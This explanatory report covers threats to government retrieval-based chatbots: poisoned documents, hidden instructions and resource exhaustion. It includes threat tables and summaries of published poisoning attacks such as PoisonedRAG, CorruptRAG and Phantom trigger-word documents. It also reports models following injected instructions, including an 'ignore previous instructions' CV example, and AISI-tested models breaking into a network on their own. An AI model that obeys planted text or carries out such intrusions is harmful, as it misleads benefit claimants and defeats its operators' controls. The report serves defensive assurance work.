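# Retrieval poisoning and denial-of-resource attacks on public-sector chatbots: threat models and assurance

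## How a government chatbot finds its answers, and three ways to attack it

A government chatbot is an online service that answers questions about taxes, benefits, visas and similar matters in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage plausibly. On its own, the model relies only on its training, so it can give a confident wrong answer about a rule that changed last month. Many public bodies therefore pair the model with a search engine, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the system searches a document store, an indexed collection of official texts, and the model writes an answer from what the search found.

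America.gov, a portal the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Its British counterpart, GOV.UK Chat, comes from the Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit behind the central government website GOV.UK. GDS has published an unusual amount about how the chatbot works. Besides the usual assets, whoever secures such a service has to protect the document store, where a false text can change the answers other people get, and the metered computing that every answer depends on, which an attacker can use up.

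Much of the public detail about GOV.UK Chat comes from *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 7 October 2025. The record covers a test version, open for four weeks to at most 2,000 people. The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the service to users of the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). In the first weeks, more than 7,800 people asked the chatbot over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

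The service has changed since the test, and outsiders can follow the changes only in part. In August 2026, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as experimental. It still answered only from GOV.UK guidance and gave source links for every answer. Travel advice had been added to the index by December 2025, according to *govuk-chat-opensearch*, a page of GDS's developer documentation. DSIT's record names the model as Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, but in March 2026 GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) mentioned only "Claude models" and said the system could use new ones as they appeared. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the engineering account GDS published in May 2026, describes the version people tested in 2025, so the model, ranking rules and prompts may all have changed since.

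### How a page becomes searchable

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the test version could search about 100,000 of them, DSIT estimated. GDS had filtered out documents likely to contain personal data, along with content that suits a chatbot badly. Software then cuts each remaining page into chunks. A chunk is a section of a document that the system stores and retrieves as one unit, and in GOV.UK Chat it is usually one heading with the text under it. The 100,000 pages yield roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven to a page. (That this figure matches the page count of the whole website is a coincidence.)

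An embedding model, in this case Amazon's Titan, computes an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can measure how close two texts are much as it would measure the distance between two points on a map, but with many more coordinates. A question about "money while I'm off having a baby" can match a section on maternity pay even if they share almost no words. The chunks and their embeddings go into a search index, which the chatbot searches instead of the live website.

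The index keeps up with the website through a message queue, a waiting line for data. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, GOV.UK's publishing system puts a copy on the queue, and Chat's indexing program picks it up. The developer page *Message Queue consumption* sets out what happens next:

1. The program checks that the index does not already hold a newer version of the page.
2. It checks that the page is in English, of a supported type and not withdrawn. If the page fails, the program deletes whatever the index held for that address.
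3. It splits the page at its headings and compares the new chunks with the stored ones.
4. It computes fresh embeddings for the chunks that are new or different, and updates the index.

These checks cover a page's format, language and status, but not whether its text is true. Chat relies on the department that published the page to ensure accuracy. A false page that gets through publishing therefore enters the index by the same route, and as quickly, as a true one. A correction normally reaches the index just as quickly. However, if the program hits an error that its developers did not anticipate, it discards the message and does not retry. The old chunks would then stay in place until someone updates the page again or re-indexes the site.

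### One question, from the app to the answer

Suppose someone types "How do I get maternity pay?", a sample question from the government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. The person has signed in to the app and opted in to Chat. The app sends the question through an intermediate server to Chat's system, where a simple pattern-matching program checks it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If the program finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user.

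A language model then does two jobs before Chat generates an answer. One is to run the input guardrail. A guardrail is a check that can block a question before generation or an answer after it. According to the developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the model passes or fails the user's question depending on whether it looks like an attempt to manipulate the system. The other job is routing, in which the model sorts the message by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that GOV.UK content can answer) and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, Chat can ask the user to clarify it. The maternity question is clear, so it goes on to the search.

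Titan turns the question into an embedding, and the search software finds the chunks whose embeddings lie nearest. A second step re-ranks these by their metadata, with weights that GDS chose for each type of document, so that current and relevant guidance rises. The k chunks that rank closest to the question, the top-k, go to the model. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the search as

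$$\mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto D_q = \{d_1, \dots, d_k\},$$

where the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ takes a question $q$ and a store $\mathcal{D}$ and returns $k$ documents. However large the store, the model sees only those $k$. An attacker who wants to change an answer has no need to outnumber the true pages; it can be enough to get one text into the top-k for the right question.

Software then assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. As GDS developers described in *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), it puts each retrieved chunk alongside the question and GDS's instructions, which tell the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. Each chunk is labelled with a description of its page and the headings above it. The user's earlier messages in the same chat also serve as context, according to the public guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

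The model handles all this as tokens, units of text that are often parts of words and in which providers also bill. It writes the answer one token at a time. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before it. The hardware can process all the prompt tokens together because they are available at the start. But each answer token depends on those before it, so the model has to run again for every token it adds. Very long prompts and very long answers therefore strain a service in different ways, and an attacker can aim for either.

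Before the user sees the answer, another model call checks it against a numbered list of things that GDS wants to keep out, including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any it finds. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that GDS chose a single call over a separate one for each item in July 2024, because separate calls would have used more tokens, time and money, and more of the provider's rate limit (its cap on use within a given period). An answer that passes goes to the user with links to the pages behind it. In the pilots, answers took an average of 10.7 seconds to reach the user. GDS would like to show the first words sooner, but that would mean redesigning some of its guardrails.

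Counting the steps, one ordinary question sets off about four calls to a language model and one to the embedding model.

### Jailbreaks, poisoning and exhaustion

Public discussion of chatbot security has mostly been about jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model say what its operator has forbidden. When GDS began its first public pilot, it reassured users in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that harmful outputs would reach only "people who want to make the technology misbehave". That is broadly right for jailbreaks. The manipulative text stays in the attacker's own chat, and GOV.UK Chat keeps a separate history for each signed-in user, so someone else who asks about maternity pay a minute later gets the usual answer. The operator can still be embarrassed if the attacker publishes the result. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in its two pilots and blocked them all.

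The reassurance fails for retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters documents in the store so that the chatbot answers as the attacker wants, or fails to answer. Arzanipour and colleagues define it formally. The attacker adds a set of documents $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$ to the store, which becomes $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$, and succeeds for a target question $q^*$ if

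$$\mathcal{R}(q^*; \mathcal{D}') \cap \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}} \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if the search returns at least one of the planted documents. For a public service this definition is too generous in one respect and too narrow in another. It counts retrieval as success even if the model ignores the planted text and answers correctly, and it leaves out an attacker who edits a genuine page instead of adding a new one. It does make clear that the person who asks $q^*$ plays no part in the attack. The attacker can also tie the planted text to words that are common in questions on one topic. Every other question then gets its normal answer, and an operator who samples answers at random may see nothing wrong.

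A denial-of-resource attack uses up a service's compute, quota or budget until the service slows, stops or becomes too expensive to run. The attacker may send a very large number of questions, or fewer questions that each require an unusual amount of work. The chatbot's answers may still be correct, but people wait longer, get an error message, or find that the operator has switched the service off because the month's budget is spent.

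| | Jailbreak | Retrieval poisoning | Denial-of-resource attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A user, in their own chat | Anyone who can get text into the document store | Anyone who can send questions, or plant text that makes answers expensive |
| Who suffers | Usually only the attacker's conversation changes; the operator's reputation may suffer | Other users who ask about the affected topic | All users, and the operator who pays |
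| Where the attack sits | In the question and the chat history | In the document store | In the computing, quota and budget behind every step |
| How long it lasts | Until the conversation ends or the user clears it | Until someone corrects or removes the text and the index updates | While the extra load continues, or until the quota or budget renews |
| What trace it leaves | An odd question in the logs, which GDS keeps for 12 months | A document in the store, and links to it beside ordinary-looking questions and answers | Unusual volume, length, delay or cost |
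| Which guardrail could see it | The input guardrail; the output guardrail if the answer contains something on its list | Not the input guardrail, since the question is innocent; the output guardrail only if the answer contains something on its list | Neither, since both judge content; each check also uses compute |

The last row matters most to anyone reading a supplier's security claims. A perfect record against jailbreaks is evidence about the guardrails that check what users type and what the model writes. It provides little evidence about who can change the store, and none about what happens to the bill when traffic rises a hundredfold.

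### Where the three run together

The classes overlap most in indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the model reads, rather than typing them in as its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

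Operators cannot fix this the way they would fix the older database attack in the title, in which an attacker supplies data that the database runs as a command. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency as saying that a language model is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". In the formula above, GDS's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks are all part of the same $x$. Labels that mark each part may help, but they are also tokens in $x$.

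In a RAG chatbot, a document that contains an instruction to the model enters by the same route as any other poisoned document and affects the model much as a jailbreak does. The victim is whoever asks the question that retrieves it. If the instruction is to write at enormous length, this is also a denial-of-resource attack, because innocent users' questions trigger the long answers. Thousands of jailbreak attempts also consume compute, even if every one fails, because the check that rejects them is itself a model call. A poisoned document that makes the chatbot decline all questions about one benefit will look like an outage to the people who need that benefit, even though the service has spare capacity.

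A good detector of hidden instructions would deal with only one form of poisoning. Suppose a page in the store gives the wrong deadline for claiming maternity pay. The page contains no command and nothing addressed to a model, so a filter that looks for instructions would not flag it. Chat's input guardrail examines the user's question, which is harmless. Its output guardrail checks the answer against a list of problems. The full list is private, but the examples that GDS has made public do not include factual error.

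GDS's quality measures would not necessarily catch the error either. One measure, groundedness, is whether an answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved, so an answer that repeats the false deadline would score well. GDS also checks factual accuracy against GOV.UK sources, but if the assessor uses the false page, the answer will pass that check too. A subject expert might notice the error from their own knowledge, and GDS does have experts assess samples of answers. But a user who follows the link to check the answer, as the app advises, will find the same wrong date on the page.

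## Who can attack, and by what route

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how. The software team cannot write one for a RAG chatbot alone. Editors know who can publish, records staff know where uploaded files end up, and someone in finance knows what happens when the model provider's bill passes its limit. Together they can work through six steps:

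1. List what needs protection. Besides the document store and the metered computing, this includes users' conversations, the credentials that can change any of these, and the records that link each answer to the text behind it.
2. Draw the data flows, from the author of each document to the index and from the user's question to the answer. Mark every point where text or requests arrive from someone the operator does not control.
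3. List every write path, meaning any route by which text from a person or system can enter the document store. Beside it, list everything that triggers computation.
4. Name the attackers and what each of them wants.
5. State what each attacker knows and what each can change.
6. Rank the threats by harm and feasibility.

Knowledge and access need separate entries because an attacker often has one without the other. A stranger can learn a lot about GOV.UK Chat from what GDS has published, but cannot change any text in its store. A clerk at a data supplier may be able to overwrite every benefit rate overnight without knowing what embeddings are. If an operator has published its design, the threat model should assume that attackers have read it.

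For a false answer, a team can estimate harm roughly as

$$H = n \times d \times s \times a \times \ell,$$

where $n$ people a day ask the affected question, the false text stays in place for $d$ days, a share $s$ of answers repeat it, a share $a$ of readers act on it, and each of those loses $\ell$. Suppose 400 people a day ask about a deadline, the wrong date stands for five days, half the answers repeat it, one reader in five acts on it and each loses £300. The harm is £60,000. Every one of those numbers is a guess, but if staff can find the false text in one day instead of five, the loss falls by four-fifths however good the other guesses were. For a denial-of-resource attack, the team can count the people who go without an answer and the money spent.

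Feasibility is better described in words than as a number. Few public bodies have the data to estimate the yearly probability that an editor's account will be stolen, and an invented percentage looks more reliable than it is. The description only needs to cover what access, skill and money the attack takes, and whether anyone already does something similar.

### The write paths

Official publishing accounts are the obvious first route to consider, because anyone who can publish on GOV.UK can write to GOV.UK Chat's store. That includes an intruder with a stolen login, any program that publishes automatically with a stored key, and an employee who uses their own access to change a figure on a genuine page. The threat model should state how many accounts can publish to the indexed page types, and how many of them belong to people who have left.

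Some chatbots draw on texts collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. Anyone who can add content to a crawled site can then add text to the chatbot's sources, for example through a neglected upload folder, an events calendar or a comment section. The chatbot's operator usually controls none of these.

Public forms and consultations bring in text that strangers wrote on purpose for the government to read. An uploaded file becomes dangerous if it lands at a public address on an official domain, where a crawler will treat it like any leaflet. Consultation responses are subtler. A published response is a genuine official record, but what it records is one person's opinion. Once software has cut it into chunks, a paragraph that asserts a rule may no longer carry the cover page that says who wrote it. (The page descriptions on GOV.UK Chat's chunks reduce this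 problem.)

Suppliers' feeds send data such as office opening hours or payment rates from one machine to another, often without anyone reading it first. Live web search replaces the reviewed store with whatever is on the web at that moment. Staff cannot check the pages beforehand, and unless the system keeps a copy, they may not be able to find out afterwards what text the model received.

User feedback enters the store if staff or software turn well-rated answers into reference material. Saved conversations enter it if the system searches old chats to help answer new questions. Some chatbots also fail to protect the history of the current chat. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 ready-made plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight did not check the chat history that the visitor's browser sent back before accepting it. A visitor could therefore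 forge earlier messages, in most cases including ones that the model would treat as the operator's instructions. These messages affect only the attacker's conversation unless the service saves the history and reuses it for others.

The list of computation triggers is shorter, but it should include more than the question box. Guardrail checks, automatic retries and scheduled tests all call a model. Each changed page needs new embeddings, so an intruder with a publishing account can also run up indexing costs. If several services share one account with the model provider, a flood of requests to one service can use up the quota for all of them.

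### Closed and open stores

GOV.UK Chat draws on a closed, edited store, in which an identifiable official publishes each page through a system that requires an account. To poison the store, an attacker has to become an editor, or corrupt or impersonate one. However, a chatbot that answers only from central guidance may have little information about a local council's own rules.

At the other extreme, the store takes in whatever the public posts. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins and tested their scrapers, the tools that copy a website's text for the chatbot. Fifteen collected third-party content, such as customer reviews, along with the owner's text. To check live sites, the researchers picked 100 online shops at random that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments. When the researchers asked those shops' chatbots about particular complaints,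 13 gave details that only the reviews contained. The researchers planted no content themselves, and they may have missed some cases because they asked each chatbot at most five questions. The sample doesn't directly measure the risk to government chatbots, although the wider set of more than 10,000 websites included local governments and universities.

Seven plugins passed this text to the model with the same authority as the operator's instructions. Thirteen of the 15 did not show in their dashboards which texts the chatbot had retrieved, so a site owner who noticed a strange answer would have had trouble finding its cause.

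Many public services fall between these extremes. A store built from forty agency websites uses only official addresses, but an attacker could still poison it through whichever site is worst maintained. Closing the store also does not prevent resource exhaustion, because the public must still be able to submit questions.

### What attackers already do

Criminals have been placing files on official websites for years. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scam PDFs on the subdomains of 14 websites that intruders had probably compromised, including local government portals and university pages. The PDFs repeat fake support numbers for payment services such as Apple Pay, and their official web addresses help them rank higher in search results. In one case, a search engine's AI summary listed the scammers' number as a contact alongside genuine advice. Graphika had tracked the same number in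 nearly identical scams since at least November 2016.

Graphika and ZeroFox both sell monitoring. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) lists fake contact details on several university sites and on the site of Pennsylvania's gaming regulator. Older confirmation comes from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group with nothing to sell. It found PDFs advertising hacking services on the .gov sites of at least six states and five counties, according to TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites*. Tech Newsday's *Spam campaign targets government, websites with hacking ads* (2023) dates that campaign to June 2023.

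These cases show that strangers can get files onto official domains. The scammers were after search rankings, so these are not examples of a poisoned government chatbot. But a crawler that accepts any address ending in .gov would collect such a PDF along with the real leaflets, and the PDF would match a question about how to contact an office.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched the web for hidden instructions to AI systems. They covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, added cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections.

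Only the Common Crawl part supports an estimate of how common they are. They appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. Website operators had placed four-fifths of them, more than half of these in technical headers that a program indexing page text would probably never read. Third-party contributions, such as job adverts on a recruitment site, contained 2,124, and comments and other user posts contained 220. Those two groups are the closest to what a public-sector crawler might collect.

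The most common aim across the whole set was disruption. In 8,469 cases, the text contained instructions to produce garbage such as random numbers, endless repetition or enough text to exhaust the model's limits, so planted text that wastes computation is already in circulation. Such text rarely works. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. However, the scrapers that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly strip that structure out.

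In April 2026 Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl, using its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that the search found pranks, helpful notes for AI assistants, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and some malicious attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but SecurityWeek gives no count, so the rise could have started from a few dozen cases or from thousands. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had already published.

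Both searches were for phrases addressed to a machine, so neither could have found a page that only gives a false deadline. Their low counts of hidden instructions are not evidence that false facts are rare.

### Who would bother

Fraudsters have the clearest motive and the best-documented habits. They would most likely plant a telephone number, a payment address or a made-up fee, because each brings victims to them. Graphika found that the payment scammers targeted people already looking for somewhere to report a fraud. Someone asking a chatbot about a missing benefit payment is similarly worried and ready to hand over identity details.

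Political groups want visible disruption, which an outage provides. In January 2026 the NCSC warned that Russian-aligned activists were continuing denial-of-service attacks on UK organisations, and it singled out local government. These groups typically flood a website with traffic. Flooding a chatbot would cost the operator more, because answering a question costs far more than serving a page. A political attacker who wants to go unnoticed might prefer to change what the chatbot tells people about voting or eligibility for a disputed benefit.

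An insider with a grievance needs little technical skill to attack, because they know which pages get a second reader and their edits look like routine work. The team cannot measure this threat through web searches, so it has to judge it from its own access lists and personnel history.

Pranksters wrote much of what the web searches found. One of Google's examples was an instruction for visiting AI assistants to tweet like a bird. This is harmless on a shopping site, but if it happened on a benefits service, newspapers could widely report it within a day.

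Finally, some people use public chatbots to write code or homework so that they don't have to pay for a model. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, injected prompts got chatbots to do such unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when the plugin did not clearly separate the operator's messages from other text, and in 0% to 25% when it did. In a separate check, 13 of 162 visible chatbots had stopped working because the owner's model quota had run out. Nobody established why the quotas ran out. The cause could have been ordinary demand on a small budget, which a threat model should also cover because users experience the same outage.

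### How far AI makes break-ins cheaper

Stealing an editor's access has usually taken either a successful phishing email or a skilled intruder with plenty of time. A test published on 1 December 2026 suggests that the skill is becoming cheap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

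The test conditions affect how far this result applies to a publishing system. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords, so they began much like an intruder already inside the network.

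The result therefore applies mainly to an attacker who already has access to a department's network, for example through one infected laptop, and wants to reach the publishing system from there. The test network had no editors, so the result does not show how easily a model could trick one into giving up a password. It also does not show whether the models would have escaped notice.

Criminals may soon have access to a model without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would be downloadable in the first half of 2027. However, the Institute cautions that the comparison does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

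Attackers are already using weaker tools. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws software makers were discovering. Three weeks later the agency said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools were cheap but noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, some of the attacks caused downtime.

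For most public bodies, this justifies changing the rating for takeover of a publishing account from "needs a skilled intruder" to "within reach of a determined amateur", provided that the network has ordinary weaknesses such as a forgotten key, an unpatched server or an account nobody closed. If it has none of these, the older rating may still be right for now.

### Matching threats to the standard catalogues

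Suppliers and auditors often describe threats using terms from three catalogues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, last revised in 2025. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, lists techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The categories below come from the 2025 editions of the NIST and OWASP documents. ATLAS changes more often, so a threat model based on it should include the version used.

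| Threat to the chatbot | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts in the store | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| Hidden instructions in the store | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | Prompt Injection |
| Floods and costly questions | Availability attacks, including energy-latency attacks | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting | Unbounded Consumption |
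| Stolen publishing account | No specific category | Valid Accounts | No specific category |

The heading under which NIST lists knowledge base poisoning can mislead a buyer, because a product that detects only injected prompts could nominally cover that heading and still miss false facts. A stolen publishing account, in the bottom row, may be the most damaging route into a closed store, but two of the three catalogues leave it to conventional security. A team that starts from a catalogue instead of its own list of write paths could easily overlook it.

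### A filled-in threat table

Ardenshire Benefits Helper, an invented chatbot for an invented region, answers questions about housing support, disability payments and a winter hardship grant, which opens for ten days a year and pays out until the money is gone. Its store holds the benefits agency's own guidance, a weekly crawl of 40 council websites including their PDFs, a nightly feed of payment rates from a supplier, and an archive of consultation responses that someone thought would be useful. Editors read users' comments on bad answers and sometimes write new guidance from them. Anyone can ask questions without signing in. The service does not search the live web, and it keeps chat histories on its own server, so users cannot forge them through the browser.

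The team gives priority A to a threat with high harm and high feasibility, B if one is high and the other medium, and C to the rest. It reviews a threat with high harm and low feasibility again whenever something makes the attack easier.

| Threat | Attacker and motive | Write path or trigger | What they know and can change | Harm | Feasibility | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake helpline number in a PDF | Fraudster, for money and identity details | Crawl of council websites | Know the common questions; can add files to one badly kept site | High: callers lose money | High: criminals already plant such PDFs | A |
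| Flood of questions while the hardship grant is open | Political group, for publicity | Question box without sign-in | Know the opening dates; can send traffic from many machines | High: people miss the grant | High: needs no access | A |
| False deadline on an official page | Fraudster or hostile state, with a stolen login | Publishing system | Know the page layout; can edit any page that the account covers | High: the linked source confirms the error | Medium: depends on ordinary security | B |
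| Altered income limit | Employee with a grievance | Publishing system | Know which pages get a second reader; can edit those that do not | High: eligible people do not apply | Medium: few people, but they already have access | B |
| Blocker document, written so that the chatbot declines questions about one benefit | Campaigner against that benefit | Consultation archive | Know how the chatbot responds; can submit any text | Medium: users can still telephone | High: anyone may respond | B |
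| Wrong payment rates | Intruder at the supplier, for extortion | Nightly feed | Know the file format; can change every rate at once | High: affects every claimant who asks | Low: needs a break-in at the supplier and plausible figures | C |
| Instruction to write at enormous length | Prankster | Comments on a crawled council page | Know that AI systems read the page; can post comments | Medium: slow answers and a larger bill | Medium: models seldom obey | C |
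| Coordinated false complaints about a correct answer | Campaigner | User feedback | Know that staff read complaints; can send hundreds | Medium: one topic affected | Low: an editor checks each change | C |
| Free coding and homework help | People avoiding a subscription | Question box | Know that a capable model is behind it; can script requests | Low: modest extra cost | High: needs only persistence | C |

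## How added documents change a chatbot's answers

Suppose someone asks Ardenshire Benefits Helper whether full-time students can get the winter hardship grant. They can, and the agency's guidance covers this under a heading. An attacker who wants students to give up on applying has added a page to a badly kept council website saying they can't, and the weekly crawl has copied it into the chatbot's document store. The chatbot's answer will change only if the search returns that page for this question and the model, given both the page and the genuine guidance, writes "no".

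*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Most later attacks meet them with fewer resources or less visibly.

### The two conditions

If the chatbot passes five chunks to the model, a planted page reaches the model only if it is closer to the question than the fifth-closest genuine chunk. In tests on 11 standard document collections, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that natural questions never retrieved malicious text that had not been tuned for retrieval. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic in treating an attack as effectively complete once a crawler has indexed the attacker's text.

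However, that study was about hidden instructions, which have little to do with what users ask. A false statement about students and the hardship grant is already relevant to users' questions about the grant. When Zou and colleagues planted false statements without adding anything to improve their ranking, the search returned 36% of them in one dataset, 48% in another and 99% in a third.

A document that only repeats the student's question would probably rank first, but it gives the model no answer to copy. In the same experiments, such documents led the model to give the attacker's answer 2% to 6% of the time.

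The share of answers that repeat the false text, $s$ in the earlier harm estimate, is therefore roughly a product:

$$s \approx r \times g$$

The attack's overall success rate is $s = rg$, where $r$ is the share of users' questions on the point for which the search returns the planted text, and $g$ is the share of those for which the model gives the attacker's answer. If $r$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.7, users get the attacker's answer to about 42% of these questions. Some researchers skip the search and put the planted text straight into the prompt, so it helps to check whether a published success rate measures $s$ or only $g$.

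Zou and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In the notation used earlier, the attacker has $M$ target questions $q_1, \dots, q_M$, wants the wrong answer $w_i$ to each, and may plant $N$ texts per question:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\big[\,\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i,\ \mathcal{R}(q_i;\ \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}})\big) = w_i\,\big]$$

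The term $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the planted texts so that the model gives the attacker's wrong answer to as many target questions as possible when the search covers both genuine and planted texts.

An attacker who cannot see the store or the model has no way to solve this directly. The researchers' shortcut was to build each text from two parts. One part carries the false answer. A language model drafts it, and the attacker checks the draft by asking a model the question with only that text as context. On average, one to three drafts were enough. The other part makes the text rank, and how the attacker writes it depends on what they know about the retriever:

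- A white-box attacker has the retriever's internal parameters. If $v$ is the part with the false answer, they can search by computation for the wording $u$ that maximises $\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(q), f_T(u \oplus v))$, the similarity between the embedding of the question and that of the joined text.
- A black-box attacker has no parameters and cannot even send the retriever test queries. They rely on the fact that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself, and repeat it in the text.

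The attacker's extra knowledge in the white-box attack made little difference. The black-box attack succeeded against Google's PaLM 2 on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three datasets, and the white-box attack succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90%. An operator would gain little by keeping the name of its embedding model secret.

### From five planted texts to one

The PoisonedRAG attack became the starting point for the field because about 90% of attempts succeeded when the attacker planted five texts per question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The number of planted texts mattered more than the size of the store. The system passed five texts to the model, and the search returned at least 89% of the planted ones on average, so the model usually had almost nothing genuine to read.

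Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the attacker to one text per question. Under that limit, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 83% of the time, while their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98%. CorruptRAG's text names the correct answer and calls it out of date, which can lead the model to disregard the four genuine texts beside it. This is a problem for a benefits service, where rates and rules do change and a notice that last year's rule no longer applies looks routine.

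*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a story, with invented events that overturn the old answer and a list of institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In one dataset, its texts ranked first in the search results far less often than PoisonedRAG's, but they changed the answer in at least 86% of cases, compared with at most 46% for PoisonedRAG's. A persuasive planted text can work without ranking first, as long as it is among the top-k results.

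The stores in that study were tiny, though. For one dataset, the researchers added 100 planted passages to between 115 and 127 genuine ones, so nearly half the store was planted. The attack succeeded least often, 61% to 63% of the time, on the dataset with 9,139 genuine passages. That result is probably the better guide to a real service, although the questions also differed between datasets.

### Documents that respond to a trigger word

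The attacks above need a target question written in advance. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) instead made a single document that the retriever returns for any question containing a chosen word, such as a brand name, and for no others. Repeating the word many times did not work, so they had to optimize the text computationally against a retriever whose parameters they had.

Depending on the document, the model either refused to answer or gave a hostile opinion. The refusal rates need to be compared with those without an attack, because some of these small models often refuse anyway. Gemma 7B declined about half the questions without an attack and 67% to 85% with one. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose from 7%–19% to 75%–93%. The attack also worked on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers from the files on a user's computer, although the researchers did not know which retriever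 it used.

On a benefits service the trigger could be the name of a benefit, so one document might affect questions the attacker never thought of. (If its effect is refusal, it is a blocker document.)

### Text that a reviewer cannot see

Staff who open a PDF before it enters the store may not see all the text that the chatbot will receive. The loader, the program that extracts text from files for the chatbot, can pick up words that never appear on screen. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 ways of hiding or garbling text in Word documents, web pages and PDFs on five popular loaders. Of 357 combinations, 74.4% succeeded. This rate covers only the loaders and does not measure how often users would have received a wrong answer. The researchers also reported high success on six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM.

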